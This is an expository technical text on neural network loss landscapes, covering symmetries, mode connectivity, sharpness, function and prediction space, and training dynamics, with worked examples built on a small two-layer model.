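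### Wider symmetries in transformers

Permutations leave large barriers between transformers, and Theus and colleagues trace much of this to a symmetry that permutation methods miss. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each position in the input. The usual normalisation steps can be rewritten to depend only on the length of this list as a vector, which rotation doesn't change. Rotating the whole stream therefore doesn't change the network's function, as long as the neighbouring weights are adjusted to undo the rotation.

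They trained small six-layer vision transformers from four random seeds, then searched for the permutations and the rotation that gave the lowest loss near the midpoint. On CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 without alignment, 0.45 when they allowed only permutations in the residual stream, and 0.00 when they allowed rotations. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 2.46, 0.53 and 0.00.

For one pair of small GPT-2-type language models, the barrier fell from 4.35 without alignment to 1.58 with permutations and 0.41 with rotations. The remaining barrier of 0.41 means that the typical probability given to the correct next token is about a third lower than expected from the endpoint losses.

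The search directly lowers the loss barrier, which is also the quantity reported, though the final barriers were measured on test data. The result still holds for a single pair of networks, because every allowed transformation preserves the second network's function. The fibres of the two networks therefore contain weight settings joined by a line of low loss.

This is weaker evidence that all solutions lie in one valley once the symmetries are removed. For that to be true, each network would need a single alignment that works with every other network. Theus and colleagues cite an argument by Ito and co-authors (2025) that alignments found by lowering the loss directly may lack this property, so network A may connect to B and B to C without A connecting to C. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) addresses a version of the problem with an algorithm that aligns a whole collection of networks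 to a shared space before averaging them.

### What connected and unconnected networks predict

A straight low-loss line can connect networks that compute different functions. Yunis reprints experiments from 2022 that trained one network for a while and then split the run into branches that saw the data in different orders. If the split came after a certain early point, random mixes of the branches' final weights nearly always had a lower training loss than the final weights. Random steps away from the final weights nearly always raised the loss. In one small image classifier with more than 300 branches, the region between the final weights spanned as many dimensions as that many points allow.

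Training accuracy was also higher inside the region than at its corners. Weights that classify different numbers of training examples correctly can't compute the same function, so for these networks the region contains more than one function.

Yunis also counted the examples that every endpoint got right, among networks that didn't fit the training data perfectly. There were substantially fewer than the average accuracy would suggest, and fewer still across separate regions. He concludes that the endpoints are not similar functions, but the result is hard to interpret because the set of examples that all the networks get right shrinks as more networks are compared, even if any two of them are much alike. If ten networks were each right on 95 percent of examples, with independent errors, all ten would be right together on only 60 percent, while any two would both be right on 90 percent. The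 comparison across regions includes more networks, so part of the further drop comes from the larger number of networks.

High barriers can also separate networks that make nearly the same predictions. Konda (2026, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*) trained 50 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Each had about 500,000 weights and learned to classify elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation, as rank 0 or rank 1 from 128 numbers per curve. The rank relates to how many rational solutions the equation has. Accuracy was about 99 percent.

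Konda compared all 1,225 pairs of networks. On average, two networks gave the same answer for 99.2 percent of the test curves, and no pair fell below 98.8 percent. But accuracy fell sharply along the straight lines between them in weight space. He measured the barrier as one minus the lowest accuracy on the line, and it ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 with a mean of 0.556. The lowest accuracy therefore averaged 44 percent, which is below the 50 percent expected from chance. Where accuracy fell to 11 percent, the mixed network must still have been separating the classes, but with most of the labels reversed.

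With two classes, networks disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so two networks with error rates of 0.9 percent must agree on at least 98.2 percent of the curves. This makes the 99.2 percent agreement less striking. The overlap in their errors is better evidence. They disagreed on only 0.8 percent of the curves, which implies that more than half of each network's errors were also made by the other. If their errors had been independent, they would hardly ever have coincided.

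It is less clear how far the agreement extends beyond familiar inputs, because 60.4 percent of the test curves had exactly the same input numbers as a curve in the training set. Konda also didn't align the units before drawing the lines, so permutations and rotations may account for most of the barriers. The 50 networks could be near-copies scattered around weight space, or different functions that happen to agree on curves like these.

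### Sharpness without a change of function

Many researchers have suspected that networks in flat minima perform better on new data than networks in sharp ones. Rescaling makes this idea hard even to state. On the small model's fibre, b = (2/a, 0), and the eigenvalues of the Hessian are a² + 4/a², a² and 0. The largest, a common measure of sharpness, is 5 at a = 1 and about 100 at a = 10. It grows without limit as a increases, but the network computes the same function throughout, so its performance on new data can't change. In 2017, Dinh and co-authors used this kind of rescaling to argue that equivalent networks can have very different sharpness.

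One remedy is to measure steps relative to the size of the weights. If a changes by a fraction of its own size, and b by a fraction of its own length, the effect on c depends only on the product of those sizes, which is 2 everywhere on the fibre. The nonzero eigenvalues are then 8 and 4 at every a. Another remedy is to use the lowest sharpness on the fibre, which is 4, at a = √2. Each remedy gives the function a single sharpness, but the first gives 8 and the second gives 4, so one still has to choose between them.

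Transformers need a more elaborate correction because rotating the residual stream changes the sizes of individual weights. Scaling steps to each weight separately would still give different results for the same function.

Even a corrected curvature can fail to show how a valley widens. If the small model's target is the zero function, its loss is ½a²(b₁² + b₂²). Every second derivative is zero at the origin, so the curvature there is zero in every direction, but the loss rises as soon as a and b both move away from zero. The measure of degeneracy used in singular learning theory accounts for this rise.

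## What the loss looks like in function space and prediction space

Unless training adds a penalty on the size of the weights, as many runs do, the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so we can also plot it over functions. Each fibre then shrinks to a single point, whether it was a hyperbola or 3.7 billion separate copies. The surface over functions is usually much simpler than the one over weights, but a network can't reach every point on it.

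### Distances between functions

A landscape needs some way of telling which positions are close together. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, use the mean squared difference between outputs:

d(f, g)² = average over inputs x of |f(x) − g(x)|².

The average is over inputs as they occur in the data, not all possible inputs. In the small model f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with whitened inputs, d is the ordinary distance between two points c and c′ in the plane. For larger networks, d has to be estimated from a sample, and Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were generally enough to estimate it to within a few percent.

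Classifiers output probabilities, for which Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, use the Bhattacharyya distance. If two networks give class k the probabilities pₖ and qₖ, their distance on that input is

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …),

and the overall distance is the average over inputs. When the networks agree, the sum is 1 and the distance is zero. If one splits its probability 50–50 between two classes and the other splits it 90–10, the sum is 0.894 and the distance is 0.11.

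The better-known Hellinger distance multiplies these sums over all the inputs, which makes it useless for long lists of inputs. If one pair of networks has a sum of 0.99 on each of 1,000 inputs, the product is 0.00004. If another pair has a sum of 0.894 on each, the product is far smaller, so the Hellinger distance is close to its maximum for both pairs. Their Bhattacharyya distances are 0.01 and 0.11, which are still easy to tell apart.

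Mao and colleagues mark two special points in prediction space. "Ignorance" gives every class the same probability on every input, and "truth" gives the right class probability one. Only the right class contributes to the sum for a network's distance from truth, so that distance is exactly half the cross-entropy, which is the height of the classifier's landscape. Networks of any size or architecture lie in the same space if they take the same inputs and choose between the same classes. For the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, that space has 450,000 dimensions.

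### One bowl in place of many valleys

For the target c* = (2, 0), the small model's loss is ½|c − c*|², a round bowl over the plane of functions. A ridge separates the settings a = 1, b = (2, 0) and a = −1, b = (−2, 0) in weight space, but in function space they are the same point at the bottom of the bowl. A path between them through a = 0 goes up the side of the bowl to the zero function and back down.

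Squared error has this shape in general. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) cites the standard result that a function's expected squared error is a constant plus the function's mean squared distance from the regression function, which gives the average correct output for each input. The constant is the noise in the data, which no function can remove.

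Squared distance is convex, so if one mixes the outputs of two functions in any proportion, the loss of the mixture is never higher than the same mixture of their losses. This means there can't be a ridge between two separate minima. The barriers between trained networks came from mixing their weights rather than their outputs.

Cross-entropy is also convex if the coordinates are the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. For an example whose right class is r, the loss is

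log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …) − zᵣ.

If the logits move in a direction v, with one entry for each class, the second derivative of the loss is the variance of those entries under the network's current probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in the logits. The variance is zero only if all the entries are equal, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. However, the loss has no minimum at finite logits. With two classes, if the correct class's logit is larger by m, the loss is log(1 + e^−m), which falls from 0.69 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5 and keeps falling as m grows.

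The bowl gives only the heights. Gradient descent still changes the weights, and they help determine which way the function moves.

### The functions a network can reach

The small model can compute every function in its plane, so it can reach every point in the bowl. Most networks can reach only part of function space, called their neuromanifold. If that set is curved, the loss on it can again have several low points, much as a winding path across a smooth bowl can go up and down.

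Petersen and colleagues proved that the neuromanifold is not convex for any network with at least one hidden layer and a commonly used nonlinear activation function. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit can compute ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x), but not their average, |x|/2, which slopes on both sides of zero and so requires two units.

The gap can be as large as one likes, because larger outgoing weights can multiply both functions by 1,000, and then their average is 1,000 times as far out of reach. It follows that one can't repair the set by including every function within some fixed distance of it. (The theorem excludes networks that could already approximate every continuous function.)

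The neuromanifold may also fail to be closed, which means that the network can get arbitrarily close to some function without ever computing it. Two ReLU units can compute

ReLU(nx) − ReLU(nx − 1),

a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 1/n. As n grows, the ramp approaches a sudden step. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean squared difference from the step is 1/(6n), but no setting of the weights makes it zero, because a ReLU network's output never jumps. If the target is the step, the loss has no lowest point and keeps falling as the weights grow.

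Petersen and colleagues show that under mean squared distance, this problem affects all the activation functions in common use. When no network attains the best possible loss, any sequence of networks that approaches it must have weights that grow without limit. If the weights are capped, some network does attain the lowest loss possible under the cap. The problem may not appear on a finite set of inputs, because a steep enough ramp fits between two neighbouring inputs and matches the step on all of them. But as the number of inputs increases, the gaps between them shrink and the ramp has to get steeper.

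The answer changes if we measure distance by the largest difference between two functions at any input. However steep the ramp is, it differs from the step by nearly 1 just to the right of zero, so by this measure the ramps don't approach the step. Tanh networks still have the problem. For example, tanh(hx)/h approaches the straight line x as h shrinks, but its outgoing weight, 1/h, grows without bound. ReLU networks with one hidden layer don't have the problem, and Petersen and colleagues conjecture that deeper ones don't either, though this is still an open question.

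### Flat spots that belong to the weights

By the chain rule, the slope of the loss in weight space combines the slope of the loss in function space with the derivative of the parameter-to-function map. It can therefore be zero for two reasons, which *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* distinguishes. A critical point is pure if the loss is already flat at that function in every direction along the neuromanifold. It is spurious if the loss does slope there, but small changes to the weights have no first-order effect on the function in any direction that changes the loss. (Critical points whose functions lie at singular points of the neuromanifold don't count as pure.) Every other setting in the same fibre as a pure critical point is also critical, but the fibre of a spurious one may contain settings where the slope is nonzero and training can still reduce the loss.

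In the small model, the slope of the loss is b·(c − c*) along a and a(c − c*) along b. Both are zero if c = c*, or if a = 0 and b is perpendicular to c*. For c* = (2, 0), the second case means a = 0, b₁ = 0 and any b₂, which is a line in weight space. Every point on this line gives the zero function, with a loss of 2. In function space, the zero function is on the side of the bowl, and the loss falls steeply from there towards c*. But with a = 0 the function can only move along b, which is perpendicular to that direction.

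The points on this line are saddles, so training is unlikely to stay there. If b₁ rises to 0.1 while a is still 0, the function doesn't change, but the slope of the loss along a becomes −0.2 and a starts to grow. Escape can still be slow, because the downward curvature of the loss is −1.56 at b₂ = 1 but only −0.04 at b₂ = 10. The same paper proves that in any linear network with one output and a smooth convex loss, every critical point is either a global minimum or a point where the network computes zero.

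A network with two outputs can also have flat spots in function space. Suppose two inputs feed one linear hidden unit through weights v, and that unit feeds two outputs through weights u. The network multiplies its input by the matrix uvᵀ, whose rank is at most one. Let the target be diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The target has rank two, so the network can't compute it. With whitened inputs, the loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of uvᵀ and those of the target.

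The best available matrix is diag(2, 0), which matches the target in the first coordinate and outputs zero in the second, for a loss of ½. The loss on the rank-one matrices is also flat at diag(0, 1), which matches only the second coordinate and has a loss of 2. If all matrices were available, the loss would fall along the straight line from diag(0, 1) to the target, but the matrices on that line, diag(t, 1), have rank two for every t except 0.

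The network has to turn instead. Let it read and write along a single direction at an angle θ from the first axis, with the best strength for that direction. Its loss is

½(5 − (1 + cos²θ)²),

which falls from 2 at 90 degrees to 1.375 at 45 degrees and ½ at 0. Other changes, such as making the output of diag(0, 1) stronger or weaker, raise the loss. So diag(0, 1) is a saddle, and a pure critical point. It comes from the limited set of functions, and every choice of u and v that computes it is critical.

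With a second hidden unit, the network can represent every 2×2 matrix, and the bowl's only critical point is its minimum, diag(2, 1). But if the new unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the network at diag(0, 1) is still at a critical point in weight space, because the loss has zero slope with respect to each of those weights. This critical point is now spurious, though neither the function nor its loss has changed. For a two-unit network with the identity matrix as its target, Marchetti and colleagues find a four-dimensional set of spurious critical points, which has the same dimension as the target's fibre.

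Under a smooth convex loss, any local minimum of a linear network that isn't global must be pure, not spurious. If the network can compute every matrix, all its local minima are global. If a narrow hidden layer limits the rank, this is still true for ordinary squared error, but that result is special to squared error, and other convex losses can have local minima that aren't global. For 3×3 matrices of rank one, squared error has three critical points for almost every target. For almost every other quadratic loss on the nine entries, the equations for a critical point have 39 solutions, counting complex ones, and *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* reports experiments with several local minima.

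The sharp points of a neuromanifold also affect which function fits best. The functions of the one-weight model f(x) = w²x₁ + w³x₂ form a curve with a cusp at zero. For the target (−1, 0.5), the closest function on the curve is the cusp, and it remains the closest if the target changes slightly. A smooth point on the curve is the closest function only for targets along a single line. Marchetti and colleagues argue that this favours singular functions, many of which a smaller network could compute. Not every singular point has this advantage, however. The zero matrix is a singular point among the matrices of rank at most one, but under squared error it is the best fit only when the target is zero.

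### When the minima correspond

A weight setting is a global minimum of the loss exactly when the function it computes is a global minimum on the neuromanifold. If a function is a local minimum on the neuromanifold, every weight setting that computes it is also a local minimum. The converse doesn't always hold, because weights can be at a local minimum when their function isn't.

*The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes* (Levin, Kileel and Boumal, 2022) gives the exact condition for ruling this out whatever the loss. The parameter-to-function map must be open at the current weights, which means that small changes to the weights can produce every reachable function close enough to the current one. In the small model, the map is not open at a = 0, b = (0, 1). The function (0.01, 0) is very close to zero, but b has to turn through a right angle to produce it.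 The map is open at the origin, where moving to a = 0.1 and b = (0.1, 0) is enough to produce the same function.

Where the condition fails, there is some smooth loss that creates a false minimum, but it needn't be the loss used in training. In the small model, squared error produces only saddles. It can produce a false minimum where a neuromanifold crosses itself, as in a curve that Levin and colleagues use as an example. Turned into a model with one weight t, the curve is

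f(x) = (t² − 1)x₁ + (t³ − t)x₂,

which computes the zero function at both t = −1 and t = 1. Let the target be (1, 1). At t = −1 the loss is 1, and it rises on both sides, to 1.07 at t = −1.1 and 1.05 at t = −0.9. At t = 1 the loss is also 1, but its slope is −4, and it falls to about 0.02 near t = 1.35. Gradient descent that starts close to −1 gets stuck at a function that it could improve from if it had arrived on the other branch.

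This depends on the coincidence that the target is exactly perpendicular to one branch at the crossing. If the target moves slightly, the minimum shifts to a nearby function on that branch and becomes a local minimum in both spaces. Training is still stuck, but switching from one space to the other no longer removes the local minimum.

Levin and colleagues conclude that no neural network used in practice satisfies the openness condition everywhere. This rules out a general guarantee against false minima, but it doesn't show how often training runs into them. Shahverdi and colleagues studied networks with polynomial activations and squared error. They found that in fully connected networks, settings with some units switched off are critical points for a substantial share of possible targets, but in convolutional networks this happens only at the zero function. They didn't determine which of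 these points are minima and which are saddles. Marchetti and colleagues cite a 2019 result that spurious local minima occur with positive probability in fully connected networks whose activation is a single power of its input.

Functions can also be close together while all their weights are far apart. The ramp n·ReLU(x) − n·ReLU(x − 1/n²) has a slope of n but a height of only 1/n. With n = 10,000, its output never exceeds 0.0001, yet any network with two hidden ReLU units that computes it has at least one weight of 70 or more, while the zero function can be computed with all weights set to zero. Petersen and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every practical activation function.

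### How the choice of inputs decides which networks are the same

Suppose the small model's two inputs are cues that always agree in the training data, so that x₁ = x₂. The functions c = (2, 0), c = (1, 1) and c = (0, 2) then all output 2x₁, so they are the same point in the prediction space of the training inputs. On the input (1, −1), where the cues conflict, they output 2, 0 and −2.

With these data, if each cue has variance one, the loss over the plane of functions is ½(c₁ + c₂ − 2)². This is a trough, flat along the line c₁ + c₂ = 2, even though each fibre (the set of weights that compute the same function) is now a single point. In the prediction space of the training inputs, the loss is a bowl again, but only because functions that agree on those inputs and differ elsewhere are now the same point.

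Sufficiently varied examples would separate these functions, but more examples of the same kind wouldn't. Marchetti and colleagues count how many examples are needed to identify the target when a polynomial network can compute it exactly. If the neuromanifold has m dimensions, fewer than m typical examples leave infinitely many functions that fit, exactly m leave a finite number, and more than m leave only the target.

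Functions that differ only on rare inputs can look the same in a sample. If two networks disagree on one input in 1,000, a random sample of 300 inputs has a 74 percent chance of missing the disagreement. A few hundred examples may be enough to estimate the average distance between two functions, but they can't show that two networks compute the same function.

Networks can also disagree on ordinary inputs. Mao and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10. The median error on the training images was 1.5 percent for fully connected networks and 0.0 percent for large ResNets, so two networks with these error rates give the same label to nearly all of them. On the test images the median errors were 39.7 and 9.6 percent, so two such networks must disagree on at least 30 percent of them.

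## How training runs compare in weights and in predictions

Training moves a network through both weight space and prediction space, and two runs can be far apart in weight space but close together in prediction space. Researchers have often used the distance between two networks' weights to estimate how much their functions differ. Benjamin and colleagues checked this in 2018 and found that the ratio of change in function to distance in weight space fell during training, then levelled off at about the same time as the test error.

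In the small model f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), the same change in weights can change the function by very different amounts. Moving b by 0.1 changes the function's coefficients, c = ab, by 1 if a is 10, but by only 0.01 if a is 0.1. Weight distance also can't be used to compare a network of 300,000 weights with one of 44 million, because their weights lie in different spaces.

### A common clock

Mao and colleagues compared the predictions of 2,296 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks differed in architecture (fully connected, convolutional, residual or transformer), optimiser, batch size, data augmentation and random seed, and some used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. They recorded each network's predictions at about 70 moments during training, which gave 151,407 points in the 450,000-dimensional prediction space of the training images. They had planned to include 3,120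 networks, but many failed for numerical reasons, especially large ResNets and transformers, so the results describe only the runs that worked.

Networks train at different speeds, so two runs can follow the same path and still be far apart at any given step. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced the step count with a measure of progress from ignorance (equal probabilities) to truth (the right labels). For a single image, the square roots of the ten class probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because the probabilities sum to one. The shortest route from ignorance to truth is an arc on that sphere. Moving the same fraction of the way along the arc for every image traces a path through prediction space called the geodesic. To measure a network's progress, they find the point on the geodesic closest to the network's predictions and take the fraction at that point. At a progress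 of ½, for example, the closest point gives the right class a probability of 66 percent on every image.

The distance between two runs is their average Bhattacharyya distance at equal progress. If one run follows the same path as another at twice the speed, the distance between them is zero.

Progress can differ from accuracy. A classifier that was always certain, but wrong on two-thirds of the images, would have a progress of 1. But among the actual networks, progress was closely related to error, with an R² of 0.95 on the training images and 0.88 on the test images.

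### Three dimensions out of 450,000

To draw the paths, Mao and colleagues computed the distance between every pair of points and looked for coordinates that reproduce those distances. This resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. But some of the coordinates count negatively, meaning that a separation along them reduces the distance between two points, so points that look far apart in the picture can be close. For example, some well-trained networks appear more than four units from truth, although their real distance from it is below 0.2.

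The first three coordinates explain 76 percent of a quantity called stress, and the first fifty explain 98 percent. On the test images, the figures are 63 and 95 percent. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, gave 84 and 96 percent for predictions on training images. The paths of very different networks therefore occupy a thin, curved region of prediction space, which Mao and colleagues call a low-dimensional manifold.

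Most of the networks start near ignorance and finish near truth on the training images, but they don't follow the geodesic between the two. Along the geodesic, predictions for every image improve at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks deviate from it because they learn easy images early and confusing ones late.

Explained stress is a measure of how well a few coordinates preserve the table of distances between points. If Λₖ are the eigenvalues of that table after centring, the stress that the first d coordinates explain is

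1 − √(sum of Λₖ² for k > d ÷ sum of all Λₖ²).

Large distances dominate this score, and many of the largest are between networks early and late in training. Mao and colleagues built another set of coordinates from four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions of networks at a progress of about 0.2 and 0.8. After they removed the points furthest from truth, these coordinates gave much the same picture as the original ones. The three dimensions therefore seem to capture mainly the line from start to finish and how the paths bend near each end. Two runs could differ on many individual images without changing that picture much.

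In a test on artificial data, Mao and colleagues compared the predictions of 200 networks with different starting weights, 0.5 percent of the way through training. Those 200 points did not lie in a low-dimensional region, although the complete training paths did. Explained stress can therefore be high even when the differences between runs are not low-dimensional.

It also doesn't show which functions the networks could compute. The same architectures can fit random labels, so they can produce a much larger set of predictions than ordinary training explores.

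### What separates one run from another

Architecture affected a run's path the most, followed by the optimiser and batch size, while learning rate and weight decay made little difference. When Mao and colleagues grouped the runs by distance, convolutional and residual networks formed one cluster, and fully connected networks and transformers formed another. Large and small ResNets followed similar paths on the training images, but the large ones got further in the same number of updates.

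Seeds mattered less than architecture, but their effect wasn't negligible. At equal progress, the median distance between a network and its configuration's average over seeds was about 0.05. For one image with two possible classes, that is about the distance between a 50–50 split and an 80–20 split. Small Bhattacharyya distances behave like squared distances, so two individual runs would typically be about twice as far from each other as from their average, or about 0.1 apart. Mao and colleagues report the same typical distance between paths within the convolutional cluster. The clustering averages over seeds, which makes the groups look tidier than individual runs would, but a separate plot of the individual runs still showed the grouping by architecture.

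Some runs left the common region. About 1,500 points, or 1 percent of the total, had the 90 percent error rate of random guessing, but their predicted probabilities were not spread evenly across the classes. These points came from 370 runs, about a sixth of the runs in the study. More than half of those runs later reached zero training error. Among the points furthest from truth, the early ones came mostly from large-batch runs of stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, and the later ones mostly from Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

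On the test images, the paths spread out more. Among networks with at most 10 percent training error, the final distance from truth was at most 0.02 on the training images but as much as 0.58 on the test images. Mao and colleagues write that all the fully connected networks make the same kinds of mistake. But in a more detailed analysis, they found that fully connected networks partway through training could make very different predictions despite having similar test errors of 30 to 40 percent. Fully connected networks and transformers also followed separate branches depending on whether their training images were randomly cropped and flipped.

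The weights showed no comparable pattern. For networks with the same configuration and different seeds, a few principal components could not explain the paths through weight space. The share they did explain fell in proportion to the number of seeds, as expected if each run moved in its own direction. Part of that scatter must come from different weight settings that compute the same function. Mao and colleagues didn't align the units first, so their comparison doesn't separate reordered units from differences in what the networks compute.

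### Why the paths share so few dimensions

Networks that can fit random labels are flexible, so a lack of flexibility can't explain why they produce only a narrow range of predictions in training, though it is the usual explanation when scientific models with many parameters do the same. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, look for the cause in linear regression, where they can calculate the training paths exactly.

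Let r be the list of errors on n training examples. Gradient descent with step size α multiplies this list by the same matrix at every step:

r(next) = (I − αK)r.

The entries of K are the inner products between training inputs, divided by n. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − αλ. Suppose α = 0.5 and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. After ten steps, 0.1 percent of the original error remains along the first direction, 60 percent along the second and 95 percent along the third. The path therefore follows one direction for a while before turning toward the next.

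K depends only on the inputs, so these rates are the same in every run. If the initial weights are tiny, every run also starts with outputs near zero and nearly the same errors, so all the runs follow nearly the same curve. Larger initial weights spread out the starting points and add dimensions.

The shared curve needs only a few dimensions. Consider the part of the variation due to the targets. If the largest eigenvalue of K is 1,000 times the smallest, a bound in the 2025 paper implies that the eleventh principal component of this part has less than 2 percent of the variance of the first. The bound holds for any number of steps, and in the paper's experiments the variance fell about twice as fast as the bound requires.

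Three quantities control the total number of dimensions: how steeply the eigenvalues of K fall, how large the target weights are compared with the initial ones, and how long training lasts. Longer training gives differences in the initial weights time to show up in more directions. The 2025 paper maps how many dimensions are needed to capture 95 percent of the variance. Fewer than three are enough throughout one continuous region, in which the target weights are at least about nine times as large as the initial weights. When the initial weights were large and the eigenvalues fell slowly, the paths needed many dimensions however long training lasted.

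Real inputs have steeply falling eigenvalues. In images, for example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so a few broad patterns account for much of the variation. The 2025 paper finds the same steep fall in photographs, in a language model's representations of text and in recordings of birds. It concludes that the low dimension comes from the task rather than from limits on what the network can compute.

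"Task" is slightly misleading here, because two of the three quantities, the scale of the initial weights and the length of training, are training choices. In the earlier study, runs stayed in a low-dimensional region even when they fitted random labels, which contain no learnable pattern. Artificial inputs that varied equally in all directions also gave low-dimensional paths, particularly when the networks started out giving every class nearly equal probability. A common starting point therefore seems to matter as well as the structure of the inputs.

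The argument is less well supported for deep networks than for linear models, because K stays fixed in linear regression but the corresponding matrix in a deep network can change as the weights change. The paper extends its bounds to kernel machines, which are nonlinear in their inputs but still have a fixed K. A mixture of several such machines also has low-dimensional paths if the eigenvalues fall quickly for all of them. Applying this result to deep networks requires assuming that they behave like such a mixture.

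When Mao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, their paths covered a region similar to the one that deep networks explored, although the linear classifiers didn't fit the data perfectly. Coordinates built from the linear models alone preserved the distances among all the models nearly as well as coordinates built from all of them, but were less accurate for distances among just the nonlinear networks. So a linear model seems to reproduce the broad course of training, but it misses some of the differences between deep networks.

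### Does the path matter only for the weights?

Training is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the route a run happens to take, even with the same data and architecture. Simon Pepin Lehalleur wrote in 2024 that a forum user called kh "seems to be claiming" that path dependence is common in weight space but rare in function space. He was discussing kh's comment *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*.

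The comment itself makes a different argument. According to kh, gradient descent finds structures that it can build in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. If two craters look identical near the bottom, but one is isolated and the other has a long valley leading into it, many more starting points drain into the second. The shape of a minimum up close is therefore weak evidence of how likely training is to reach it. kh also guesses that most structures can be reached by essentially one path, and thinks nothing interesting happens when weights drift along a surface of minimum loss. Both remarks are compatible with Pepin Lehalleur's summary.

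In another part of the comment, however, kh attributes the similar losses of networks trained with different seeds to the law of large numbers. Each run learns each of many possible structures with some probability, and the loss reflects the sum of their effects. Suppose there are 1,000 equally useful structures and every run has a 50 percent chance of learning each one. Nearly all runs will learn between 450 and 550 of them, so their losses will be similar. But two runs will typically differ on about 500 structures, because each structure has a 50 percent chance of being in exactly one of the two networks. If kh is right, similar losses are poor evidence that the networks learned similar functions.

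Experiments that deliberately train networks by different routes give some support to the view that the function a network learns depends little on the path. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi, Stapleton and co-authors, compares steady learning with grokking, in which a network performs well on new data only long after it has fitted the training data. The researchers induced both routes in three tasks: modular addition, recognising handwritten digits, and telling apart the phases of the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism. Networks on both routes learned the same features (for the Ising model, the energy of the configuration), but how efficiently they encoded those features differed by up to a factor of ten.

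In this experiment, the networks fit the claim quite well at the end of training but not during it. For a long stretch, one network could handle new examples and the other couldn't, so they were computing different functions. Networks with matching features can also differ in their outputs, since two networks can compute the same energy and still place the boundary between phases slightly differently.

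Konda's 50 transformers, with their nearly identical answers despite high barriers, provide similar evidence about endpoints, though only for familiar inputs.

Mao and colleagues also tried much more distant starting points. They first trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, using three different labellings, and then on the correct labels. On the training images, these runs soon joined the usual paths. After an average progress of 0.27, which usually took no more than three passes through the data, most were within 0.15 of networks that had started from ignorance. Two ordinary configurations are usually about that far apart, so the runs had merged only to that precision.

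The networks first trained on random labels didn't simply forget them before learning the correct ones. Their smallest distance from ignorance ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 depending on the initial weights, and they rejoined the ordinary paths at different places. On the test images, they approached the ordinary networks midway through training, then moved away and finished with a higher error. The random labels therefore had a lasting effect on the function, even though the networks had converged on the training images. This result covers only one architecture and one optimiser, but it is direct evidence against the claim that the path hardly matters in function space.

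It also complicates the practical advice in *path dependence in ml inductive biases*, a forum post about AI alignment. According to the post, a safety check made early in training has a good chance of remaining valid for the final model if path dependence is high, but later reorganisation may invalidate the check if path dependence is low. The random-label runs depended on their history, yet a check of their test predictions midway through training would have overstated how much the final networks resembled ordinary ones.

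CIFAR-10's test images come from the same collection as its training images, so they are only a mild test of how a network handles unfamiliar inputs. The small model provides a harder test when its two cues always agree in training (x₁ = x₂) and the target output is 2x₁. One run starts at a = 1, b = (½, −½), and the other at a = 1, b = (−½, ½). Both initially output zero on every training input. Each update depends on b₁ and b₂ only through their sum, which is the same in both runs, so the runs make identical training predictions at every step.

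With very small steps, the first run ends at c = (1.71, 0.29) and the second at c = (0.29, 1.71). Both fit the training data perfectly. On the input (1, −1), where the cues conflict, the first outputs 1.41 and the second −1.41. Training widened the gap between their outputs from 2 to 2.83 because it changed a but not the difference between b₁ and b₂. Weight decay would gradually shrink that difference, which the training data alone would not do.

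## Why the current function does not fix the next step of training

On the bowl-shaped loss over function space, the direction of steepest descent points straight at the target. But gradient descent takes its steps in weight space, and M, the operator that converts an error in the function into a change in the function, depends on the weights. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can therefore compute different functions as soon as training resumes.

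### The learning operator

The calculation is simplest for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let e be the error, the list of the network's outputs minus the desired ones, and let the loss be half its squared length. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and J* its transpose. The slope of the loss in weight space is J*e, so the weights move with velocity −J*e. Multiplying a small change in the weights by J gives the change in the outputs, so

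de/dt = −JJ*e = −Me.

M is the learning operator, also called the tangent kernel. It plays the role that the fixed matrix K played in linear regression, so the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue m shrinks at rate m. Each entry of M measures how strongly training on one input changes the output for another. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* that this equation is exact and doesn't treat the network as linear.

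In the small model f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), the weights move at da/dt = b·(c* − c) and db/dt = a(c* − c). The function c = ab therefore moves at

dc/dt = (a²I + bbᵀ)(c* − c),

where I is the identity matrix and bbᵀ is the matrix with entries bᵢbⱼ. The first term comes from changes in b and pushes c straight towards the target. The second comes from changes in a, which can only stretch or shrink c along the line it already lies on.

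Suppose c = (0.1, 0). If a = 1 and b = (0.1, 0), the error shrinks at a rate of 1.01 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If a = √0.1 and b = (√0.1, 0), the function is the same but the rates are 0.2 and 0.1. If the target is (2, 0), the first network's function initially changes about five times as fast as the second's.

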